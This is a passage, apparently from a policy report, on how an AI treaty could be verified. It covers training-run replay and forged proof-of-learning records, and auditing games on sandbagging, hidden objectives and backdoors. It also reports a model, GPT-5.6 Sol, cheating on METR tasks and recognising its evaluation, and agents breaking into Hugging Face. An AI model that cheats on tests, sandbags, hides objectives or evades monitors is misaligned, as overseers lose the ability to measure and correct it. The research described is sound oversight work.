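| Stretches in a 90-day run | Time between checkpoints | Share of the run that 300 samples repeat | Storage, weights only | Storage with the optimizer's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 hours | 30% | 2 petabytes | 6 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 3% | 20 petabytes | 60 petabytes |
| 100,000 | 78 seconds | 0.3% | 200 petabytes | 600 petabytes |

Sixty petabytes would fill 2,500 hard drives of 24 terabytes each. That is affordable for a company that runs 50,000 chips, although saving a checkpoint every 13 minutes would slow training somewhat. If the verifier picked its samples soon after each hash arrived, the developer could delete all but the 600 or so checkpoints at the start and end of each chosen stretch, and keep at most 3.6 petabytes.

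If the remaining checkpoints were deleted, nobody could go back and examine them with better tests. Baker and colleagues suggest storing declared programs securely until methods for checking them improve, which might deter a cheat who could get past today's tests. The same argument applies to checkpoints.

Shavit worries about the total cost, since developers would accept a burden of 1% of their training budget much more readily than one of 20%. He also takes the history of arms control as a warning that the strictest possible verification can make states less willing to comply. He therefore hopes for cheaper tests that establish less, with replay reserved for suspicious cases. For example, the verifier could ask for extra checkpoints from within a stretch of training and check whether the model's errors shrink from each one to the next. The developer could produce these checkpoints on its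 own computers, which would leave less work for the trusted cluster.

As in Cankaya's 2026 design, inspectors can apply the sampling formula to everything a site does if they divide the work into pieces of equal compute. The 50,000-chip site in the earlier example did about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP that the records described as customer traffic would be about 0.6% of the total, and about 480 samples would have a 95% chance of including a piece of it. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would need about 48,000 samples for the same chance. Sampling is far more precise than power readings, but replay only tests whether the declared work is genuine, so it can't show whether the chips were idle when the operator says they were.

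### Why honest runs don't match exactly

In step 5 the computers measure a distance instead of looking for an exact match, because on most hardware the same program gives slightly different weights each time it runs, even with the same data.

Rounding is the main reason a replay may not exactly match the original run. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 both times. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip does thousands of additions in parallel and runs faster if it can combine the results in whatever order they finish. Different types of chip also divide up the work differently, which matters if the trusted cluster uses different hardware from the developer's.

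Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues prove that, if each step adds a little independent noise, the uncertainty (entropy) of the final weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. They then measured the effect on their two classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps, and compared it with the distance between two models trained separately from different random starts.

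Repeating the whole ResNet-20 training run, with the same start and the same data in the same order, produced weights almost as far from the originals as those of an unrelated model, at about 0.96 of that distance. Replaying one step at a time gave an error of 0.001 on the same scale. With a checkpoint after every pass through the data, or every 390 steps, the error stayed well below 1, and developers of such models commonly save that often anyway. The verifier can therefore set its tolerance between the error of an honest replay and the distance between unrelated models.

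Jia and colleagues also tried to remove the noise with a setting in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, that restricts it to repeatable operations. This reduced the error over ResNet-20's full run from about 0.96 to 0.57, but training needed much more computation and the model's accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. The setting did not reduce the error for ResNet-50. On ResNet-20, saving a checkpoint after each pass gave a smaller error than this setting and didn't slow training. These models are tiny compared with a frontier model, so the effects on computation and accuracy may not carry over to a run on thousands of chips.

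Some evidence suggests that large training runs can be repeatable on suitable hardware. Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on what it described as fully deterministic infrastructure, using Google's own chips. Baker and colleagues list six causes of variation in inference and a way to remove each. The developer would record the random choices, re-run whole batches of questions together, and calculate with integers, which a computer can add in any order without changing the sum. They expect these fixes to add little overhead, but they don't claim the same for training.

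Faulty hardware is one remaining cause of failed replays. Baker and colleagues cite studies that put memory errors at up to one, or up to thirty, per billion device-hours of computation. Fifty thousand chips running for 90 days add up to 108 million device-hours, so the run might have about three errors at the higher rate. Inspectors could re-run the few stretches that failed.

Exact repeatability would be worth some sacrifice, because a tolerance that allows for noise also allows small deliberate changes. If the replay had to match the original to the last digit, the computers could compare two hashes, and the developer could keep only every tenth checkpoint and recompute the others on request.

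### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. But Shavit reports that later papers described forged records that passed the original test. A 2022 follow-up is titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

Forgery is a more serious problem under a treaty than in an ownership dispute. Someone who has stolen a model doesn't know how the developer trained it and wants to avoid the expense of training. A state that has carried out a forbidden run knows everything about it, and Shavit points out that the state might be willing to use twice the original compute to hide the run.

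Baker and colleagues see compute accounting as a partial safeguard against forgery. If the verifier already knows that little undeclared computing took place, the prover has at most about as much compute available for a forgery as the declared work would have required. But accounting also depends on checking the training run, because the accounts are only as accurate as the declarations in them.

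In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked which data produced a given set of weights, instead of whether a developer had done the training work. They call any method that can convince a verifier of the answer a proof-of-training-data, and they developed two tests.

One test concerns the random seed, a number from which a program generates all its "random" choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer commits to the seed in a way the verifier can check, it can't later choose a data order to fit a false record. The other test relies on temporary overfitting, in which models do unusually well on examples they have just read. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data the developer says came just before it, the record is suspect. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, their procedures caught various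 attacks, including all those then known from research on proof-of-learning.

Baker and colleagues collect further tests. In an honest record:

- the weights don't jump abruptly from one checkpoint to the next;
- the gradients, which set the direction of each update, aren't all nearly the same;
- the model improves with added compute roughly as other models do;
- the intermediate numbers inside the model match on replay, as well as the final weights;
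- any values that chips or network taps logged during the run turn up again in the replay.

Some of these tests are quick enough to run on every stretch, which makes up for a weakness of sampling. If one of 10,000 stretches is false, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. A test that takes a few seconds per checkpoint can cover all 10,000.

All these tests are heuristics. Researchers have tried only some of them in experiments, to a limited extent, and nobody has proved that a forger can't pass them all. The verifier still has one lasting advantage, because the developer must commit to its record before it knows which tests it will face. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of not disclosing all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A state might decide not to risk a forgery if it can't find out what inspectors will look for. But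 secret tests are hard to reconcile with the principle that both sides should read every program before it runs on the weights, so the parties would have to agree on a compromise, such as publishing the programs and keeping the test data secret.

### Checking the declared code and data

A replay shows that the declared program turns one checkpoint into the next. This is worthless if the program only looks like a training program, so inspectors also have to examine the code.

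Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the training program to have a fixed structure. In ordinary training, the program calculates how wrong the model's predictions are on a batch of data, uses this to compute the gradient, and adds a simple function of the present and past gradients to the weights. In symbols, *W*(i+1) = *W*(i) + *u*(*g*(1), …, *g*(i)), where *W* stands for the weights, *g* for the gradients and *u* for the rule that turns gradients into an update. The developer would have to submit each part as a separate function that can't access the other parts' data.

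The verifier could then require *u* to be short, for example under 10,000 characters of Python code, and could recalculate the gradients with its own function. Most of the program would leave little room for tricks, so inspectors, or an AI model that reviews code for them, could concentrate on the part that makes the predictions. Developers might have to supply two versions of their code, one in this form and one that runs at full speed, and the verifier would compare the results.

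Such a review is easier than the general search for hidden functions in software, because the reviewer only has to show that the program did not misbehave often on the recorded data, rather than that it will never misbehave on any input.

Data has less structure to check. Inspectors could compare its word or symbol frequencies with what is normal for that kind of text, or see how well an existing model predicts it. They could also trace samples to their source, such as a position in a public dataset or the program that generated them. These checks will sometimes flag legitimate data, because an honest developer might have good reasons for using unusual data, and Baker and colleagues expect synthetic data to become more common.

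The usefulness of partial replay depends on the rule being enforced. A few hundred samples are enough to enforce a ceiling on compute, because a developer can hardly hide a large amount of compute in a false 1% of a small run. But even a small dataset can matter under a ban on certain data, and if all the banned material fits into one of 10,000 stretches, the sample will probably miss it. Inspectors could catch banned material that the developer declared, because a machine can read all the declared data using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train on it. If the developer left the material out, inspectors would have to rely on the low-compute tests that cover every stretch, and how small a change those tests can detect is an open question.

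### Training on data that the model writes itself

These methods suit training on a fixed collection of text. Choi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method suited most large-model training at the time. Developers now also use a lot of reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts and the data is generated during the run.

Training a model on data it generates during the run removes some of the best protections against forgery. The developer can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't generated yet, and Shavit sees no obvious way around that. The developer also can't shuffle the data into a random order. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might manage without the random order if they checked how the developer generated the data, but don't work out the details.

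Two features of current systems also make replay harder. In asynchronous training, some chips generate attempts at tasks with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others update the weights, and the attempts arrive in an unpredictable order. Models also use tools during these attempts, such as web search, which may return different results a month later.

Replay still seems possible in principle if the developer logs enough. For each update, the log would have to include the attempts used, their scores, the version of the weights that generated each attempt, and every tool response. The verifier could then check a stretch of training in two parts. One group of machines would regenerate the sampled attempts, using the logged tool responses as input, and check whether the text matched. Another would repeat the updates from the logged attempts. Much of the work would be repeatable inference,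 which Baker and colleagues expect to add little overhead.

The text in such a log takes up little space, but the model versions take up a lot. If the developer sent out new weights every five minutes for 30 days (an invented rate), the 8,640 versions would come to about 17 petabytes at 2 terabytes each. Inspectors would have to sample the generation of attempts as well as the updates, because generation may take most of the compute.

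The verifier still couldn't confirm that a logged tool response was real. For a compute ceiling this hardly matters, since the chips did the same amount of work whatever the response contained. For a rule about data, a machine could scan the logged responses for banned material wherever they came from. Replay of asynchronous reinforcement learning looks workable in theory, but neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues tested any of this.

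The shift towards training at many sites could help inspectors, because they could re-run one site's share on a much smaller cluster than they would need to repeat a stretch of the whole run.

### Runs that the developer leaves out

A successful replay shows that this code and this data, from this starting point, produced these weights. It does not show that the model is safe, which requires testing what the model can do. It also does not rule out other runs, and a developer that wanted to break the treaty could train a second model without declaring it.

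Compute accounting is one defense against this, and Shavit proposed another. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, perhaps once every ten days on average, copy whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory, and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, check them for tampering, and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching piece of weights and a training record that leads to it. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, so only one run is likely to have produced it. A chip used in a secret run would therefore contain hashes that the developer couldn't match to any declared run.

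The calculation for sampling chips is similar to the one for sampling stretches of training. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, and the treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, 386 H100s (0.39% of the company's chips) could do that much computation in 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in that time, so a chip picked at random has a 0.37% chance of holding evidence of the run. Inspectors would need to examine about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one with evidence. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so eight inspectors would be enough.

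The guarantee is a little weaker than it sounds, because a snapshot from early in a run doesn't incriminate the developer, who could say that training stopped there. The calculation therefore applies to runs of at least twice the ceiling.

The number of inspections grows with the number of chips and shrinks as the ceiling rises. If firms in one or more countries pooled their chips for a secret run, inspectors would have to treat all the chips in the world as one stock. Shavit estimated that with 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an H100, detecting runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. By Epoch's count, the world now has about 20 million frontier chips. If each were equal to an H100, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require about 1.5 million inspections a year and 1,500 inspectors.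 That is a big agency, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

Getting chips to take the snapshots is the harder problem. Chipmakers would have to approve only software that takes them, and a state might suspect a rival's chipmaker of cooperating with the rival's government. Many of the chips in use in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Chips also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell whether a given chip should be recording weights. He would exempt some chips at first and press owners to include more of them over time. If states could not agree on this software, they would have to rely on accounting and the search for hidden sites.

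### Who keeps the checkpoints

In the version that suits a treaty, the developer keeps the checkpoints and the verifier holds only their hashes. In Jia and colleagues' version, the developer encrypts the checkpoints so that the verifier can decrypt them, which is reasonable if the verifier is a court but not if it is a rival state. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* predicts that commercial firms will hesitate to share such a record even in an ordinary licensing arrangement, because it includes the weights.

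Under Shavit's plan, the developer sends the files only to an isolated cluster that both sides trust, and only the test result leaves the cluster. If the developer refuses to supply a file, or the file doesn't match its hash, the verifier treats that as a sign of guilt, much as a financial auditor would. The plan requires the two sides to build such a cluster, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Harack and colleagues, however, include a similar facility in a scheme they think could be ready within a few years with serious effort.

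Replay therefore needs the weights, and more sets of them than any other check, because an inspector who had only the finished model would have nothing to replay. But no person has to read the weights, since computers can compare the replayed weights with the saved ones and report only whether the difference is within the tolerance.

A failed replay is harder to handle than a successful one. If an honestly declared stretch of training fails one time in 1,000 because of a bug or a gap in the logs, an honest developer has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 samples. The machines can repeat the stretch, and if it passes, no further investigation is needed. If it fails every time, an engineer has to find out why, and she may need to read the developer's code and examine the run in detail. The treaty would have to specify in advance whether that engineer works for the developer, the other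 state or a third party.

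## Whether testing through an API can measure what a model can do

Replaying a training run can confirm which weights it produced, but someone still has to run the model to learn what it can do. The least intrusive way is through an API, and how much an inspector learns depends on what access the API gives her. She might get the product that customers use, the same model without its safeguards, or an interface that also lets her train the model further or read its activations. If none of these is enough, she has to work with the weights directly.

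### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model fails a test, inspectors can't tell whether it lacks the ability or they failed to bring the ability out. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and *e* the chance that the test would bring out the ability if the model has it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is *p*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *pe*). Starting from 50%, a failure leaves the probability at 33% if *e* is 50%, 9% if *e* is 90%, and 1% if *e* is 99%. A genuine success takes the probability to nearly 100% whatever *e* is.

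Repeating a test does not necessarily raise *e*. If a model gives weak answers to every ordinary prompt, 10,000 prompts work no better than ten. Inspectors can't try every input either, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments can receive 10^100 different inputs of 20 fragments. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the worst behavior testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce.

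Nobody knows *e* for a frontier model, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers study *e* indirectly by building models whose hidden abilities or behaviors they know, then testing which kinds of access let other people find them.

### The public product and the model without safeguards

Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests, and many run separate filters over the questions and answers. An inspector who gets refusals from the public version has measured those safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. Limits on how many questions a customer may ask can also leave her with too few answers for a statistically sound result, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Testing the public version suits a treaty that regulates what the public can get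 out of a product, but not one that limits what a model is able to do, because the developer, or anyone who steals the weights, can run the model without the filters.

Developers sometimes give evaluators access to a version of a model that doesn't refuse and has its filters off, without sharing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think that querying such a version gives a better idea of the most a model can do, and that reading its chain of thought helps to tell a refusal or a weak effort from real inability. If this version fails a task, the evaluator can mostly rule out refusal as the reason. The failure could still come from a poor choice of prompts and tools, or from someone having trained the model to do badly.

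OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). METR could query the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, and it could read the raw chain of thought. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

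| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A treaty that banned models with a horizon above 48 hours would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule and ban it under the other two. Access to the weights would not have settled the matter, because the dispute is about what counts as a success. METR instead used the long-term trend in the field and other benchmark scores to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied those scores, and a treaty inspector could hardly base her finding on scores from the party being inspected.

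### What a little more training brings out

Prompting doesn't change a model, but an evaluator who can fine-tune it can also find abilities that appear only after small changes to its weights. Che and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and used eight published methods to make it "unlearn" knowledge relevant to biological weapons while keeping its other skills, which produced 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five ways of searching for effective prompts and six ways of tampering with the model's activations or weights, including fine-tuning. They measured recovery by the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives about 25%.

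| Version of the model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Under a ban on models that score above 60%, an inspector limited to prompts would have cleared all four altered versions, but tampering raised three of them above that threshold. The tampering took no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning on at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

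On the original model, prompts did slightly better than tampering. Deeper access helped when someone had suppressed the ability, which is the case a treaty inspector worries about most. The recovered scores levelled off at about the original 70%, which suggests that the extra training uncovered old knowledge more than it taught anything new.

Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Against private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, it did so on only 60, so even fine-tuning can underestimate what a model can do. All the experiments used descendants of one small model, and frontier models may behave differently.

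### When the model is built to do badly

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability, whereas deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", makes a model look weaker in a test than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tried to detect sandbagging. A red team trained two of five models to underperform on some tests. The other three were not sandbagging, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to draw suspicion. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

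The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and run probes on the activations, and it judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and cleared one of the two sandbaggers, writing that this was the only model of the five that should be deployed. Tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples, the team judged two of the five correctly.

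That final score understates what training achieved. Training on one correct example of the tested task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The blue team ran out of time to try this on one of them, and the researchers confirmed it after the game. But the same training also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

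An inspector who enforces a ceiling on capability needs the highest score she can get out of the model, and she often doesn't have to decide why the first score was lower. But with enough further training a model can learn almost anything, so the treaty must specify how much training counts, perhaps one worked example or sixteen. Otherwise, some honest developers will break the rule through abilities their models did not have when the inspector arrived.

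Training on examples of other tasks did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, so the inspector needs a correct example of the task itself. For the abilities that governments fear most, she may not have one or may not want to write one down. The study is also small, with ten models over two rounds and a single blue team, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models that underperform without being built to do so might be harder to unlock than the ones they built.

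### Fine-tuning without the file

Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team the models' raw weights from the start. In the first stage, the team could read, run and probe them, but it did worse than chance. Being allowed to train the models mattered more than having the weights. This is the best argument for testing through an API, because the training can happen on the developer's machines.

Some companies already sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer queries the result without receiving the weights. Che and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has never published. Charnock and colleagues add that an API can also offer some of the tools for examining a model's internals.

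Having a developer train its model on an inspector's examples creates problems for a rival state that a customer would barely notice. The developer sees the examples, and a state's correct answers to weapons questions may be as secret as the weights. The inspector has to trust that the developer did the training she asked for and, separately, that it used the right model. An interface that returns more information also leaks more about the model. Evaluators like to have the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word because they make scores less noisy, but Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's size and architecture.

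None of this requires a copy of the weights to leave the site. If the treaty defines its ceiling by a named test and a fixed amount of further training, inspectors using a fine-tuning interface on trustworthy machines could do nearly everything they could do with the weights themselves.

### What reading the activations adds

Reading a model's internals sometimes helps when its answers are misleading. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to conceal that it knew the user was female. When asked directly, it refused to say, but its activations during the refusal carried strong signals for "female". In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), researchers changed activations while a model ran and found substantial bias in its predictions, even where changing only the inputs had shown little.

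Activations are weaker evidence of what a model can do than a completed task. They may show that a model represents a fact, but not that it could carry out a long project with that fact, and no current method turns them into a score that a treaty could cap. Inspectors would mainly use them to identify low test scores that need further investigation.

Experiments on hidden behaviors, rather than abilities, give a mixed picture of how much internal access helps. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, one side trained models with hidden objectives, and teams with different tools tried to find those objectives. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods for reading internals could recover the objectives, while asking the model succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions.

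Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger comparison and got a different answer. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behavior. With an ordinary chat window, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% using only queries. A helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

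The tools that read or changed activations did worse than that. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the others they made little difference or made the results worse. The agent often failed to use a tool, or couldn't separate its useful output from noise. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so better investigators might get more out of the same data. Still, the result counts against the assumption that deeper access always helps investigators find more. It also shows that "query access" is too broad a term for a treaty, since a customer's chat window may not allow the query technique that worked best.

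Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows that queries can miss behavior a model was trained to have. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views that would help him. The behavior appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out and almost never elsewhere. Five fixed questioning techniques never found it unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favored. Even then, no technique found it in more than 17% of attempts.

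Another AI model did find it by reading samples of the training data. The reviewing model picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the total, though it was less precise as the share fell. A verifier who had a machine review the data could therefore learn something that she could not learn from chatting with the model or, perhaps, from examining its weights.

### Models that recognize a test

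A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Taylor and colleagues cite several studies in which frontier models could tell when they were being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. For an inspector, the effect resembles sandbagging, but an honest developer might not know about it.

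METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and so would probably catch worse misbehavior. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to evade detection. It thinks no test shortly before release can show whether a model really behaves better or is hiding its misbehavior. Finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

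Much of that access does not involve weights. An evaluator can check whether a model acts differently under test by comparing its test answers with logs of its ordinary work inside the company. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gives three reasons why examining only the finished model is not enough: the model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), it may do damage inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier in development.

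### Backdoors that the weights don't reveal

Even complete access to a model's weights does not guarantee that inspectors will find hidden behavior. Lamerton and Roger cite experiments in which hidden triggers, or backdoors, survived safety training, and in which training a model against them sometimes hid them instead of removing them. Simple probes on the model's activations did detect such backdoors, but it is unclear whether they would work on a model trained to resist probing.

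In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can find by querying it. For certain simple kinds of network, they also proved that the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the full network and its training data. This stronger proof rules out a method of inspection that works on every network, but it doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a frontier system, because the networks it covers are far simpler than a language model.

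A developer who plants a backdoor must do it through the training data, the code or the program's random choices. Replaying the declared training tests all three, though only as well as the replayed samples allow. For a treaty, this favors checking how the developer trained the model over examining the finished weights more closely.

### What evaluators get today

The EU has gone furthest in giving regulators the legal power to evaluate models. *Article 92* of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses can face a fine.

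The Act itself does not mention weights here, but the rules for applying it, published on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, say that access may include the model's weights, internal access and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and that it must suit the purpose of the evaluation. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An earlier draft also listed every level of access that the company gives its own employees, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reported. So a regulator with legal power over companies has concluded that it might sometimes need the weights, but it must justify each request.

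Charnock and colleagues find that under voluntary arrangements, outside evaluators can mostly only query a model, get little information about it, and usually have days instead of weeks. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post METR published. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

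In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators" with access like an employee's. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays for this work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

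A more independent arrangement followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

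OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which makes tools for interpreting models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, made in the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

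These arrangements are only weeks old, so it is too early to know whether embedded evaluators find things that queries would have missed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them, which is similar to a treaty's system of declarations.

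### From a cooperative company to a rival state

Anthropic chose METR, invited it in, and can ask it to leave. Anthropic gains credibility if METR finds problems and Anthropic fixes them, whereas a state that has broken a treaty gains only if the inspectors find nothing. Studies of willing developers therefore probably overstate how well the same tests would work on an unwilling one. Of the experiments above, the sandbagging game is closest to the treaty setting, and the blue team lost. The game's rules also barred the red team from training models to defeat the activation probes, a rule that a hostile state would not follow.

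Keeping these secrets also matters more between states. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from a nonprofit that it trusts enough to give office space, so it would presumably show a foreign government less.

API access to a model without safeguards might be the hardest thing to grant. Giving METR this access is a small risk, but giving it to a rival's inspectors lets them use the model's capabilities for as long as the test lasts, even though the weights stay secure. A thousand questions on sabotaging networks, each with a 1,000-word answer, would give them a million words of the model's best advice. A machine that graded the answers and released only the score would avoid this, but both sides would have to trust the machine.

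National institutes could do the hands-on testing at home and report the results, but a rival country would have little reason to believe them. The two countries most likely to sign a treaty also don't yet have matching arrangements for this. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but no rule gives independent evaluators an ongoing role inside a developer. A Chinese government framework does list models that deceive evaluators as a risk, though only as guidance, so the two sides worry about some of the same failures.

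Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such proposals as well as their safety benefits, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for both embedded evaluators and a block on chip sales to China in the same September essay. Either side would be equally suspicious of an offer from the other to let in foreign evaluators.

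## Whether the model tested is the model in use

A test result applies only to the model that the prover submitted. A company could submit a weak model, pass the test, and then run a stronger one for its customers or its own staff. An inspector could not detect this from the full weights of the submitted model.

A hash commitment partly solves this problem by establishing which file passed the test, but the chips may be running something else. The prover's software can list what the chips have loaded, but the verifier has no reason to trust software that the prover controls. The verifier needs evidence from the running model, most obviously its outputs.

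### Recognizing a model by its answers

Customers of commercial AI services already face a mild version of this problem. Many companies sell access to the same open model, and a company can save money by running a smaller model instead, or a "quantized" version with weights rounded to fewer digits. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services offering Llama, Meta's open model, in which the answers from 11 services were statistically incompatible with the published weights.

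A model writes text in fragments called tokens and gives every possible token a probability of coming next. *One Token Is Enough* uses these probabilities to identify models cheaply. The auditor asks a model many times for a random number between 1 and 100, and the pattern of answers differs from one model to another.

A test like this needs a reference to compare the service's output against. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sees only the text that the service returns, but runs its own copy of the advertised model to calculate how likely that model was to produce the text. Anyone can do this with an open model. For a closed model, the auditor would need the weights, or a set of answers from a copy it trusted.

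Honest providers also choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, and an auditor may mistake a harmless choice for a different model. *API-TAIL* describes partial substitution, where the provider answers only a small share of requests with another model, as the hard case. It would be even harder to detect under a treaty, because a company that cheats to save money has to do it often, while a state might need its forbidden model for one request in a thousand, none of them from an inspector. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) likewise says that audits relying on output alone are often not very robust.

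### Recording the traffic and re-running a sample

Instead of asking its own questions, a verifier can check work that the chips have already done for ordinary users:

1. The developer commits to each approved model by handing over the hash of its weights.
2. A device on the cables into and out of a group of chips hashes everything that passes, and sends the verifier only the hashes.
3. The developer keeps the traffic itself, with a record of how the chips processed it.
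4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
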